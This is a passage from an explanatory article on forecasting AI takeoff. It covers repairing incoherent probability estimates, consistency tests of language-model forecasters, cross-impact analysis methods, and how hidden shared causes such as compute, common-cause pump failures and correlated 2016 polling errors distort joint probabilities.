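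*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied the idea to nearly half a million probability estimates that about 16,000 people made for events connected with the 2008 American presidential election. Weighting judges by their likely credibility made the results significantly more accurate than repair alone. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* asked people a few extra related questions and used the answers both to repair their estimates and to weight them. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

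Part of the benefit may come from giving less weight to people who say 0.5 when they mean "I don't know". Someone who gives 0.5 to each of three exclusive branches has a total of 1.5, so their answers get little weight.

These results may not carry over to takeoff. In an election, people who follow politics closely may also take more care over their numbers, so coherence could be a sign of knowledge. A panel on AI could include a perfectly coherent statistician who knows little about chips and an expert chip engineer whose branch probabilities sum to 1.2. Too few forecasts have resolved to check which of the two deserves more weight, so repairing everyone's estimates and weighting them equally is easier to defend.

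Interviewers can also prevent some incoherence by asking forecasters how much more likely one outcome is than another. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* combines this method with repair and weighting. If a forecaster thinks slow progress is three times as likely as rapid progress, and moderate progress is four times as likely as rapid progress, the ratios are 3 : 4 : 1. Dividing each number by their total gives probabilities of 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125, which necessarily sum to 1.

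### Consistency tests of AI forecasters

A language model can fill in a large tree in minutes, including the conditional probabilities that no human expert has time to estimate. Paleka and colleagues tested whether such answers are consistent with each other. They took questions from forecasting platforms and news articles, had a model write logically related versions, and asked the AI forecasters each version separately. One of the forecasters was o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The table shows how often its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6.

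| Test | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no more probable than one it guarantees | 27% | 18% |
| A joint probability is within its bounds | 24% | 23% |
| The multiplication rule holds | 41% | 66% |
| Conditionals average to the marginal | 47% | 45% |

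The two tests with the lowest failure rates are easier to pass because they only require an answer to fall within a range. More than half the failures were on differently worded questions. This is a problem for using the answers in a tree, because the probability on a branch would depend on how the question was worded.

Models whose conditional probabilities came closest to satisfying the multiplication rule also tended to forecast most accurately. Across the models tested, the correlation between violations of the rule and forecasting error was 0.92 for the platform questions and 0.71 for the news questions. Checking whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1 was a poor guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. The study included only a few models, and better models may be better at both coherence and forecasting. Still, if there is time for only one test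 of an AI forecaster, the multiplication rule looks like the best choice.

Correcting the estimates was less successful. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a small model several related questions, adjusts the answers until they agree, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. The system's answers became more consistent on the tests used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not become reliably more accurate.

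This doesn't contradict de Finetti's result, which concerns the total score for a set of related estimates. In the example with three branches, the repair lowers the first estimate from 0.45 to 0.383. If the first branch occurs, the repair has made that estimate worse, and the total score improves only because the other two estimates got better. A system that returns only one answer from each set can miss this improvement.

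The study only tested models from 2024, so its failure rates may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026. The tests are still useful, particularly for questions that won't resolve for years. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028, which anyone can use to test a newer model now. A forecaster who uses a model to fill in a takeoff tree can run a small version of these tests by asking for each probability in a fresh conversation, with at least two wordings.

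### What the tests can't detect

A forecaster who knows nothing can easily pass a few tests. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question will give an event and its opposite probabilities that sum to 1, give the same answer to every wording, and have conditional probabilities that average to the marginal. This forecaster fails the multiplication rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5, but an equally ignorant one who treats every event as an independent coin toss passes that test too.

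The tests can't detect outdated information either. Karger and colleagues included a quiz about current AI, which said that in August 2025 AI could complete software tasks 2 hours 17 minutes long in half of attempts. By February 2026, when the survey closed, the Government Office for Science's figure was 12 hours. An economist who answered in October and never revisited the forecast could have been coherent but out of date by the time the survey closed.

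Most importantly for a tree, the tests allow very different assumptions about how events depend on one another. If A, B and C have marginal probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, the probability that all three happen can be anything from 0 to 0.4. A forecaster who treats them as independent gets 0.12, while one who thinks B would happen only together with both A and C gets 0.4. Both estimates pass every test, although the second is more than three times the first.

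## Using cross-impact analysis when events influence one another

The range from 0 to 0.4 is wide because marginal probabilities contain no information about how A, B and C affect one another. A full tree would supply that information, but it puts the forks in one fixed order, which is awkward when events influence each other. AI that can replace the best researchers (A) would probably speed up a lab's algorithms (B), and faster algorithms would make such AI easier to build. The multiplication rule allows a tree with A at the root, but P(B|A) then has to cover both futures in which A came first and helped cause B and futures in which B came first and helped cause A. An expert who pictures only one kind of future may give the wrong number. With ten events, there are more than 3.6 million possible orders.

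Cross-impact analysis is a foresight method in which experts estimate how each event would change the probability of every other event, and a computer combines the estimates. No one has to choose an order for the events.

### Gordon and Hayward's procedure

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966, after asking whether forecasts could be based on judgments about how future events interact. In *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), Gordon recalls that it began as a card game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away. Each card described an event and gave its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to determine whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the other events, for example by making event 12 more likely by 10% and event 53 less likely by 15%. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, but sometimes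 did best by investing in a different event that would make it more likely.

In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program:

1. Analysts choose the events, usually between 10 and 40.
2. Experts give each event an initial probability.
3. The experts fill in a matrix that shows how each event, if it happened, would affect each of the others. In 1968 they used scores from −10 to +10. Later versions ask for conditional probabilities.
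4. The computer picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's probability, the event happens.
5. The computer adjusts the probabilities of the events it hasn't yet decided.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has decided every event. This is one "play", and it produces one scenario.
7. It runs many plays and counts how often each event happened. These frequencies are the new probabilities.

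The small tree already has P(B|A) = 0.5. Let C be the event that a downloadable model is close behind the best closed one, and suppose the forecaster adds P(C|A) = 0.6 and P(C|B) = 0.65. Bayes' rule gives the other three entries in the matrix.

| If this event happens | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known (initial) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| A | – | 0.50 | 0.60 |
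| B | 0.75 | – | 0.65 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.52 | – |

For step 5, Gordon's 1994 version uses odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose the computer picks A first and draws 0.35, so A happens. B's initial odds are 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67, and its odds given A are 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so A multiplies B's odds by 1.5. A also multiplies C's odds by 1.5, from 1 to 1.5, which raises C's probability to 0.60. The computer then picks B and draws 0.42, which is below B's new probability of 0.50, so B happens too. B multiplies C's odds by 1.86, from 1.5 to 2.79, which raises C's probability to 0.74. The computer draws 0.81 for C, which is above 0.74, so C doesn't happen. The play has produced the scenario "A and B, but not C".

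If an event doesn't happen, the computer uses a second set of multipliers, which it calculates from probabilities such as P(B|not A). Over many plays, A, B and C happen almost exactly as often as their initial probabilities imply, and all three happen together in about 22% of plays.

The result depends on what the experts meant by their initial probabilities. In some studies, they judge each event as if none of the others will happen, and the program then adds the effects of the others. In other studies, their probabilities already account for the other events, as the forecaster's do here. In that case, large differences between the initial and final probabilities suggest that the experts' answers conflict or that combinations of three or more events matter.

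Analysts can also use the matrix to test policies. In Gordon's example about the chemical industry, experts give declining returns on conventional research a probability of 0.20, which rises to 0.40 if governments intervene more in innovation. When the program runs again with intervention certain, declining returns occur in only 29% of plays, about half the increase the experts expected. This appears to be because the order of events is random, so in half of the plays the program determines whether declining returns occur before intervention can affect the result. Similarly, in a test where chemists do much of their research on computers, the probability of declining returns should fall from 0.20 to 0.05, but the program gives 0.13.

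Taking the events in random order is reasonable if nobody knows which would come first and each entry in the matrix means "the probability of this event if the other has already happened". But an ordinary conditional probability includes cases where either event comes first, so experts who assume the other event has already happened aren't giving conditional probabilities, and analysts can't use Bayes' rule to check their answers. The questionnaire has to make clear which meaning experts should use.

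### What pairs of events leave undecided

The forecaster never estimated C's probability after both A and B. The 0.74 came from the program's rule for combining two influences, and other values fit her answers equally well. Her conditional probabilities give three pairwise joint probabilities:

```
P(A and B) = 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30
P(A and C) = 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36
P(B and C) = 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26
```

Let t be the probability that all three events happen. The marginals and pairwise joints then determine the probabilities of the other seven scenarios.

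| Scenario | Probability | If t = 0.16 | If t = 0.21 | If t = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | t | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| A and B only | 0.30 − t | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| A and C only | 0.36 − t | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B and C only | 0.26 − t | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A only | t − 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B only | t − 0.16 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| C only | t − 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
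| None | 0.42 − t | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

No probability can be negative, so t must be at least 0.16 (because of "B only") and at most 0.26 (because of "B and C only"). The pairwise estimates have narrowed the original range of 0 to 0.4 and ruled out the 0.12 that independence would give. They can't narrow it further, because every value from 0.16 to 0.26 is consistent with all the forecaster's estimates.

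This gap could decide whether the government in the earlier example spends $2 billion on defences. Suppose the defences bring their $10 billion saving only if A, B and C all happen. The threshold for spending, 0.2, then lies inside the range for t. The government could settle the decision by estimating the probability of C given that A and B both happen. The joint probability of A and B is 0.30, so it should spend the money if that estimate is above 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67.

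Marginal and pairwise probabilities leave much more of the joint distribution undecided as the number of events grows. They supply six of the seven probabilities needed for three events, but only 55 of the 1,023 needed for ten.

### Godet's SMIC method

Jean-Claude Duperrin and Michel Godet wanted a method that didn't depend on a rule for updating probabilities. In 1974 they published SMIC, whose French name means "cross-impact systems and matrices". It treats the experts' answers as imperfect expressions of a coherent opinion and looks for the scenario probabilities closest to those answers.

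In *Les scénarios du développement de l’énergie nucléaire à l’horizon 2000*, Duperrin, Godet and Puiseux (1975) used SMIC to study nuclear power in Western Europe. They defined six events, including high nuclear output, a united Europe and strict environmental laws against nuclear plants. Eighteen experts answered the questionnaire. A full set of answers has 66 numbers: six marginal probabilities, 30 probabilities of one event if another happens, and 30 if the other doesn't.

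Six events make 2⁶ = 64 scenarios. The computer chooses probabilities for all 64 that are non-negative, sum to 1 and make this total as small as possible:

```
  sum over all pairs of  [ P(i|j) × P(j)  −  P*(i and j) ]²
+ sum over all pairs of  [ P(i|not j) × P(not j)  −  P*(i and not j) ]²

P  = the expert's answers
P* = the probabilities implied by the 64 scenarios
```

This is a form of least-squares repair, and it can change an expert's answers a lot. One expert gave the environmental laws a probability of 0.70 overall, but 0.10 with a united Europe and 0.30 without one. To be coherent, the overall probability had to be between 0.10 and 0.30. SMIC changed the three numbers to about 0.55, 0.54 and 0.55. These are coherent, but unification now has almost no effect on the probability of the laws, whereas the expert had said it would make the laws much less likely.

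The output is a ranking of scenarios by probability. The same expert's most probable scenario had a probability of 0.121 and combined strict laws, successful new energy sources and a preference for quality of life over growth, with little nuclear power and no united Europe. The five most probable scenarios had a combined probability of about 0.49.

Such a ranking can expose scenarios a team has wrongly dismissed. A Spanish handbook of Godet's methods, *La caja de herramientas de la prospectiva estratégica*, describes a study of the French steel industry from 1990 and 1991. The team had written six scenarios based on three uncertain developments: slow economic growth, strong environmental pressure and strong competition from other materials. When it calculated probabilities with a later version of SMIC, the six scenarios together had a probability of only 40%. Each of the three combinations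 it had left out was more probable than any it had included. The most probable, at 0.237, combined all three developments. The team had ruled it out because strong environmental pressure seemed a luxury that was unlikely when growth was slow.

SMIC doesn't resolve what the pairwise probabilities leave undetermined, though. In the running example, the total is zero for every t from 0.16 to 0.26, so the method provides no basis for choosing among these values. At 0.16 the most probable scenario is that none of the events happens, and at 0.26 it is that all three do. Either scenario could therefore rank first, depending on how the software chooses among equally good solutions. Panula-Ontto (2016), in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, notes that Godet and his co-authors themselves acknowledged that SMIC has several solutions and that its choice among them is partly arbitrary.

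The method also ignores the order in which events happen. Duperrin and colleagues explain that tracking the order of ten events would raise the number of probabilities from 5,120 to about 10 million. Order could matter in a takeoff, because an international agreement may do more good before AI automates research than after. Analysts can include the most important ordering by defining it as a separate event, such as "an agreement takes effect before AI automates research".

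### Cross-impact balances

Some analysts doubt that experts can give meaningful probabilities but still want to know which outcomes fit together. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balances for this purpose at ZIRIUS, a research centre at the University of Stuttgart. He introduced the method in 2006 and published a book on it, *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, in 2023. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* recommends the method for subjects that people understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to work through mentally. Researchers typically use it to study energy, climate and sustainability.

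As the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains, analysts list the main variables, or "descriptors", and the states each can take. They then use expert opinion or published research to score how strongly each state of one variable promotes or inhibits each state of the others. A scenario consists of one chosen state for each variable. To test it, a computer adds up the scores that every possible state of each variable receives from the states chosen for the other variables. The scenario is self-consistent if no variable has a state with a higher total than the one chosen.

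Suppose the variables are three events, A, B and C, each of which either happens or doesn't. If an event happens, it gives each of the others +1 for happening and −1 for not happening. If it doesn't happen, the scores are reversed. Take the scenario in which A and B happen but C doesn't. "C happens" receives +2 and "C doesn't happen" receives −2, so the scenario fails. Only two of the eight scenarios pass: all three events happen, or none does. In each of the other six, one event differs from the other two, and the scores from those two favor the opposite outcome for it.

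A self-consistent scenario can be improbable. In the table of eight scenarios, the two self-consistent ones have a combined probability of t + (0.42 − t) = 0.42, whatever the value of t. The other six have a combined probability of 0.58. Influences that make an outcome more likely don't make it certain, so many futures will contain an event that the other events made less likely.

Cross-impact balances are therefore better for checking whether scenarios are consistent than for estimating how probable they are. A writer who combines rapid automation of AI research with stagnant algorithms could use the method to find which assumption conflicts with the others. But in this example, someone who drew a tree from only the self-consistent scenarios and made their probabilities sum to 1 would leave out more than half of the possibilities.

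*Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2022) objects to methods that don't use probabilities for a related reason. Risk assessors usually want an estimate that is at least as high as the true risk. If they discard scenarios as inconsistent without knowing how probable those scenarios are, they can't know whether the estimate is high enough.

### Recent probabilistic versions

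Salo and colleagues ask experts how many times more likely one event becomes when another is known to happen. This "cross-impact multiplier" is P(B|A) ÷ P(B), which for A and B is 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25. P(A|B) ÷ P(A) gives the same value, 0.75 ÷ 0.6 = 1.25. The multiplier is 1.2 for A and C and 1.3 for B and C. Experts can give a lower and an upper bound for each multiplier, and a computer then calculates the lowest and highest risk consistent with all the bounds.

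That procedure works only if the experts' statements are consistent, and they often aren't. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) therefore fits the scenario probabilities to inconsistent statements by least squares. It keeps the marginal probabilities fixed and adds one variable at a time, because fitting every scenario at once soon exhausts a computer's memory.

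The researchers tried the method on a study of how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. The study had 11 uncertain factors with three possible outcomes each, giving 3¹¹ = 177,147 scenarios. Experts rated the cross-impacts from −3 to 3, and the researchers converted the ratings into multipliers from one third to three. Some ratings were impossible to satisfy. For example, the experts thought that steady growth of the 3D-printing industry would make some outcomes for printing costs more likely and none less likely, but exactly one of those outcomes had to occur, so making one more likely must make another less likely. A laptop still fitted probabilities to all the scenarios in 3.9 seconds. The fitted probability that 3D-printed spare parts would not play a large role in either peacetime or a crisis was 41%.

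Roponen and Salo acknowledge that pairwise answers usually leave many sets of scenario probabilities possible. Their program tends to produce one close to giving every scenario the same probability. In the running example, the closest such set has t = 0.21, just above the government's threshold of 0.2. But closeness to equal probabilities is not evidence about AI, so the government shouldn't use it to decide how to spend $2 billion. Roponen and Salo also show how to find the highest and lowest probabilities that fit the answers, which for t are 0.26 and 0.16. A cautious government would plan using 0.26, while one that wanted a better estimate would ask the forecaster for the probability of C given both A and B.

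### Objections and replies

The number of judgments grows roughly with the square of the number of events. A matrix of ten events needs 90 conditional probabilities, and one of 40 events needs 1,560. Gordon warned that for experts filling in such matrices, "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Symmetric multipliers cut the numbers to 45 and 780. Experts can also skip a pair of events that they consider conditionally independent given a third. In Roponen and Salo's example of an imaginary island, nuclear power and energy storage are conditionally independent given the amount of renewable energy. Even 90 judgments are far fewer than a full tree of ten events would need, but they don't fully determine the joint distribution.

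Asking about groups of three events would give more information, but ten events form 120 such groups. An analyst can choose the few that matter most to a decision, as the government did with A, B and C.

Another problem is that the results can depend on the rule for updating probabilities. Duperrin and colleagues complained that earlier versions of cross-impact analysis gave as many results as there were formulas. In the running example, multiplying the odds gives a probability of 0.22 for all three events, while multiplying the probabilities gives 0.23. The formula Gordon printed starts from the initial odds each time, so a program that follows it literally counts only the most recent event and gives 0.19. The government would spend the money under the first two rules but not under the third.

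Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Refining a probabilistic cross-impact methodology for scenario analysis*, a student project, interpreted the cross-impacts in Roponen and Salo's method differently and got significantly different joint probabilities for some scenarios, but concluded that both interpretations were workable. Analysts can run several rules and publish the range of resulting probabilities, which at least shows readers how much the results depend on the choice of rule.

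Gordon's rule exaggerates risk when warning signs overlap, because it treats each sign as new evidence. Applying the rule to the superforecasters' separate estimates for the four warning signs in the conditional trees study would raise a 0.25% risk of extinction from AI to nearly 80%. Their estimate for all four signs together implies a risk of only about 3%.

Experts may also confuse influence with correlation. Duperrin and colleagues found that people can estimate how likely an effect is given its cause, but often give much the same estimate for the cause given the effect. Someone who falls out of a high window will probably die, but few people who die have fallen out of a window. One of Gordon's own matrices contains an inconsistency of this kind. Event A has an initial probability of 0.25 and event B has one of 0.40. A raises the probability of B to 0.50, and B raises the probability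 of A to 0.60. Each entry is within its permitted bounds, but the first implies a joint probability of 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 and the second implies 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The entries may be sensible estimates of how strongly each event influences the other, but they can't both be conditional probabilities.

Asking for multipliers prevents this conflict because one number covers both directions. Roponen and Salo also cite evidence that people judge relative sizes better than absolute ones. It is less clear whether a matrix produces better forecasts than asking for each event's probability directly. Gordon called the assumption that experts judge conditional probabilities more accurately "unproved". Panula-Ontto finds that analysts rarely use cross-impact methods, partly because practical software is lacking, so there is little experience with which to settle the question.

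Like the small tree, a matrix entry can't show whether one event causes another or both have a common cause. Roponen and Salo give the example of a building with a heat alarm and a smoke alarm. If one rings, the other probably will too, because both respond to the fire. But setting off the smoke alarm by hand won't make the heat alarm ring. For the same reason, a matrix can mislead anyone who uses it to choose a policy.

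Duperrin and colleagues came close to this mistake. They calculated that doubling the probability of strict environmental laws would reduce the probability of high nuclear output by 140%, and suggested that governments could use such figures to judge the effects of legislation. A probability cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figure can only be a guide to small changes. Even then, it is a guide to the effects of legislation only if the laws cause the fall. The expert's answers would be the same if public hostility to nuclear power produced both the laws and the low output, and then repealing the laws might change output very little.

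Analysts can add a suspected third factor to the matrix as a separate event and ask whether the other events still affect one another once it is known. But someone has to think of it first because, as Gordon points out, a study excludes any influence missing from its list of events. The multipliers of 1.25, 1.2 and 1.3 are equally compatible with AI researchers speeding up algorithms and helping downloadable models catch up, and with A, B and C having no effect on one another but all depending on the supply of computing power.

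## How a hidden shared cause distorts branch probabilities

If A, B and C all depend on compute (the computing power used to develop and run AI systems), that alone can produce all three multipliers. Suppose compute for AI research will be ample with probability 0.6 and scarce with probability 0.4. The forecaster gives each event one probability if compute is ample and another if it is scarce, and treats the three events as independent within each case.

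| | If compute is ample (0.6) | If compute is scarce (0.4) | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI can replace the best researchers | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B: a lab's algorithms improve five times as fast | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| C: a downloadable model is close behind | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

These numbers are invented, and researchers disagree about how tightly compute limits AI progress. The marginal probability of A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. All three marginals match those the forecaster has used from the start, so looking only at them would not reveal that the events share a cause.

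### What happens to the joint probabilities

To find the probability that all three events happen, the forecaster multiplies within each case and then adds the two results. If X stands for ample compute:

```
P(A and B and C) = P(X)     × P(A|X)     × P(B|X)     × P(C|X)
                 + P(not X) × P(A|not X) × P(B|not X) × P(C|not X)

                 = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7  +  0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2
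                 = 0.2016 + 0.0024 = 0.204
```

The same method gives the probability that none of them happens: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216. Multiplying the marginals would give 0.12 both for this outcome and for all of them happening.

| Number of events that happen | With the shared cause | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.216 | 0.12 |
| One | 0.272 | 0.38 |
| Two | 0.308 | 0.38 |
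| All three | 0.204 | 0.12 |

The average number of events is 1.5 in both columns because it is the sum of the marginal probabilities, which are the same in both. The events all depend on compute, so they tend to occur together, which raises both the probability that all three happen and the probability that none do. A forecaster who ignores this dependence therefore underestimates the probability of all three events (0.12 instead of 0.204) and overestimates the probability of at least one (0.88 instead of 0.784).

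For any two events, the size of the error is:

```
P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)
    = P(X) × P(not X) × [P(A|X) − P(A|not X)] × [P(B|X) − P(B|not X)]
    = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06
```

Ample compute raises the probability of each event by 0.5, so the error is 0.06 for every pair. Adding 0.06 to each product of marginals gives joint probabilities of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.26, the same as in the cross-impact example. Those pairwise probabilities are consistent with a probability between 0.16 and 0.26 for all three events, and the compute model gives 0.204. The error is large when the forecaster is unsure about the cause and the cause strongly affects both events. If she were 95% sure that compute would be ample, the error for each pair would be about 0.01.

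The error changes direction if the cause helps one event and hinders another. Ample compute might let the leading labs pull further ahead of downloadable models. Suppose C has a probability of 0.3 if compute is ample and 0.8 if it is scarce, which keeps its marginal probability at 0.5. The probability of all three events falls to 0.096, below the 0.12 that independence gives, and the probability of at least one rises to 0.916. A forecaster who knows that branches share a cause therefore also has to know whether it makes each branch more or less likely.

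### Conditional probabilities can carry the missing information

A tree that omits compute can still give the right probabilities. If A is at the root, followed by B and then C, the tree must use P(B|A) = 0.5 and P(C|A and B) = 0.204 ÷ 0.30 = 0.68. The probability that all three happen is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.204. The probability of C is 0.52 after A without B, 0.56 after B without A, and 0.28 after neither.

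A forecaster who leaves C at its marginal probability of 0.50 gets 0.15 for the full path. If she conditions C on A alone, she uses 0.60 and gets 0.18, and if she conditions it on B alone, she uses 0.65 and gets 0.195. The government in the earlier example needed a probability above 0.2 to justify spending $2 billion on defences, so it would refuse if it relied on any of these three estimates. At 0.204, the spending roughly breaks even. At 0.12, which assumes full independence, it would appear to lose $0.8 billion on average.

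The forecaster reaches 0.68 in two steps. She first updates her probability of ample compute, given that A and B both happen. Of the 0.30 probability that both happen, 0.288 comes from futures with ample compute, so the probability of ample compute rises to 0.288 / 0.30 = 0.96. She then calculates the probability of C: 0.96 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.68.

People might stop short of this because, when asked about C given A and B, they look for a direct effect of AI researchers or better algorithms on downloadable models. In this example, the only connection is through compute, which the question doesn't mention. The first step also requires reasoning from effects to their cause, which Duperrin and colleagues found people do badly. A specialist in downloadable models may have good reasons for her 0.50, but some of them will be reasons to expect scarce compute, and she has to notice that those no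 longer apply given A and B.

Even a model built to include such connections can make them too weak. In October 2020, FiveThirtyEight's election forecast gave Donald Trump a 13% chance of winning Pennsylvania, a closely contested state. In *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman looked at the model's simulated elections in which Trump won New Jersey, a highly unlikely result. Trump won Pennsylvania in 39% of them. Gelman thought this was far too low, because a Trump win in New Jersey would mean that something unusual was happening, and Pennsylvania should then be an easy win for him.

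Forecasters can also update too far. Gordon's cross-impact rule raised C's probability to 0.74 after A and B, above the 0.7 it would have even if compute were certain to be ample.

### What one result says about the others

When events share a cause, whether one happens is evidence about whether the others will. If A happens, the probability of ample compute rises from 0.6 to 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.8. The probability of B then becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, and that of C becomes 0.60. If A does not happen by its date, the probability of ample compute falls to 0.3, that of B to 0.25 and that of C to 0.35. A forecaster who treats the events as independent would leave B at 0.40 and C at 0.50 in both cases.

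Once the forecaster knows that compute is ample, B has a probability of 0.6 whether or not A has happened. Preventing A would leave the probability of B at 0.40, because compute is the only link between them.

A shared cause also makes a forecaster's record less informative than it looks. Suppose someone makes ten optimistic predictions about AI and all ten come true. If every prediction depended on ample compute, the record may show little more than one good guess about compute. Statisticians measure such overlap by correlation, which is 0 for independent events and 1 for events that always happen or fail together. For A and B it is 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 0.25. If each of n predictions has the same chance of coming true, and every pair has correlation r, then:

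```
effective number of observations = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

for ten predictions with r = 0.5:  10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8
```

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves this formula for a different problem, drawing many answers from one AI model. The proof compares variances, which measure how far a result typically strays from its average. The variance of the number of successes is the sum of n variances, one for each result, and n(n − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair. Each covariance is r times the variance of a single result. Correlation therefore multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, and dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent results that would be equally reliable.

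If a forecaster is right 70% of the time, the success rate measured from ten independent predictions is typically off by about 14 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5 between predictions, the typical error is 34 points, so a perfect score is no longer surprising. More predictions of the same kind hardly help. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) solves the formula for the number of observations needed. Its result shows that at this correlation, it takes 19 predictions to provide as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and no number of predictions can provide as much as two.

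The formula describes the reliability of a success rate, but exactly how strong the evidence from a perfect run is depends on how the correlation arises. For example, suppose a cause is equally likely to be present or absent, and ten predictions each have a 0.85 probability of coming true if it is present and 0.15 if it is absent. Their correlation is about 0.5. The probability that all ten come true is 0.10, compared with 0.001 for calling ten independent coin tosses correctly. A perfect run is therefore a little more surprising than calling three tosses correctly in a row.

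Comparisons between forecasters have the same weakness. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this may overstate confidence that one model is better than another. It suggests that the variety of its subjects lessens the problem, but a set of questions about takeoff lacks that variety. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that if organisers split one event into two that always happen together, the event counts twice in everyone's score. It suggests giving each block of related events equal weight, which in a takeoff competition might mean counting ten questions driven by compute as one.

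### Backups that fail together

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because reactors rely on backups. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails 1% of the time it is needed. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail 0.01% of the time. But a flood, a design fault or a maintenance mistake repeated on both pumps could disable them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

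The engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to calculate the risk in 1975, the year of the American reactor safety study. His beta-factor model divides each pump's failures into a shared fraction, β, and a remainder that is independent. If q is the probability that one pump fails, and a tenth of failures are shared:

```
P(both fail) ≈ β × q + [(1 − β) × q]²
             = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)²
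             = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011
```

Both pumps fail about 0.1% of the time, roughly eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The calculation is the same as for compute, with a shared cause that is rare but always makes both pumps fail. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from that cause, so adding a third identical pump would lower the probability that all the pumps fail only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. With ten pumps and a β of just 0.01, the probability that all ten fail would be about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10²⁰ if failures were independent.

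The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component, which is too simple for a system with three or four pumps. In the 1980s engineers developed versions that also allow for failures of some pumps but not others. One of them, the alpha-factor model, uses the fractions of recorded failures that affected exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. American regulators and the electricity industry published joint guidance in 1988. The beta factor is still used because it needs only one extra number, and an international standard for electronic safety systems suggests it.

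The same reasoning applies to a takeoff tree in which a disaster requires several safeguards to fail. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) points out that an outside factor can affect several stages of a process that uses AI, and borrows methods from finance and reliability engineering to represent this. Perrier also notes that little data exists on AI failures. Nuclear engineers can estimate β from records of past failures, but assuming that a tenth of AI safeguard failures are shared is a guess. Assuming that none are shared is also a guess, and usually a more dangerous one when the safeguards are meant to back each other up.

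### The 2016 election forecasts

The 2016 American presidential election shows how much such an assumption can matter when forecasters have almost the same data. A candidate wins by collecting states' electoral votes, so a forecast has to combine the odds in many states. Every major forecaster expected Hillary Clinton to beat Trump, but their probabilities differed greatly. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance in its final forecast, The New York Times (2016) gave him 15%, and HuffPost (2016) gave Clinton 98.2%, leaving him less than 2%. Drew Linzer reports in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* that his model gave Trump about 12%. Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton Election Consortium, gave him 1–2% in the final weeks.

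Trump won, largely because he narrowly carried Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where the polls had shown Clinton ahead. FiveThirtyEight found that she fell short of its polling averages by four points in Michigan, five in Pennsylvania and six in Wisconsin.

Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2017), in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, identified several causes of polling error that could affect many states at once. College graduates were more likely both to answer polls and to support Clinton, and many state polls didn't correct for this. Voters who decided in the last week favoured Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and 17 in Pennsylvania.

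More polls couldn't solve this. As Quanta Magazine (2016) explains, averaging removes errors that have separate causes, because some favour one candidate and some the other, but errors in the same direction remain. Linzer removed the polls from the two companies that had supplied 29% of his state polls, and his results hardly changed.

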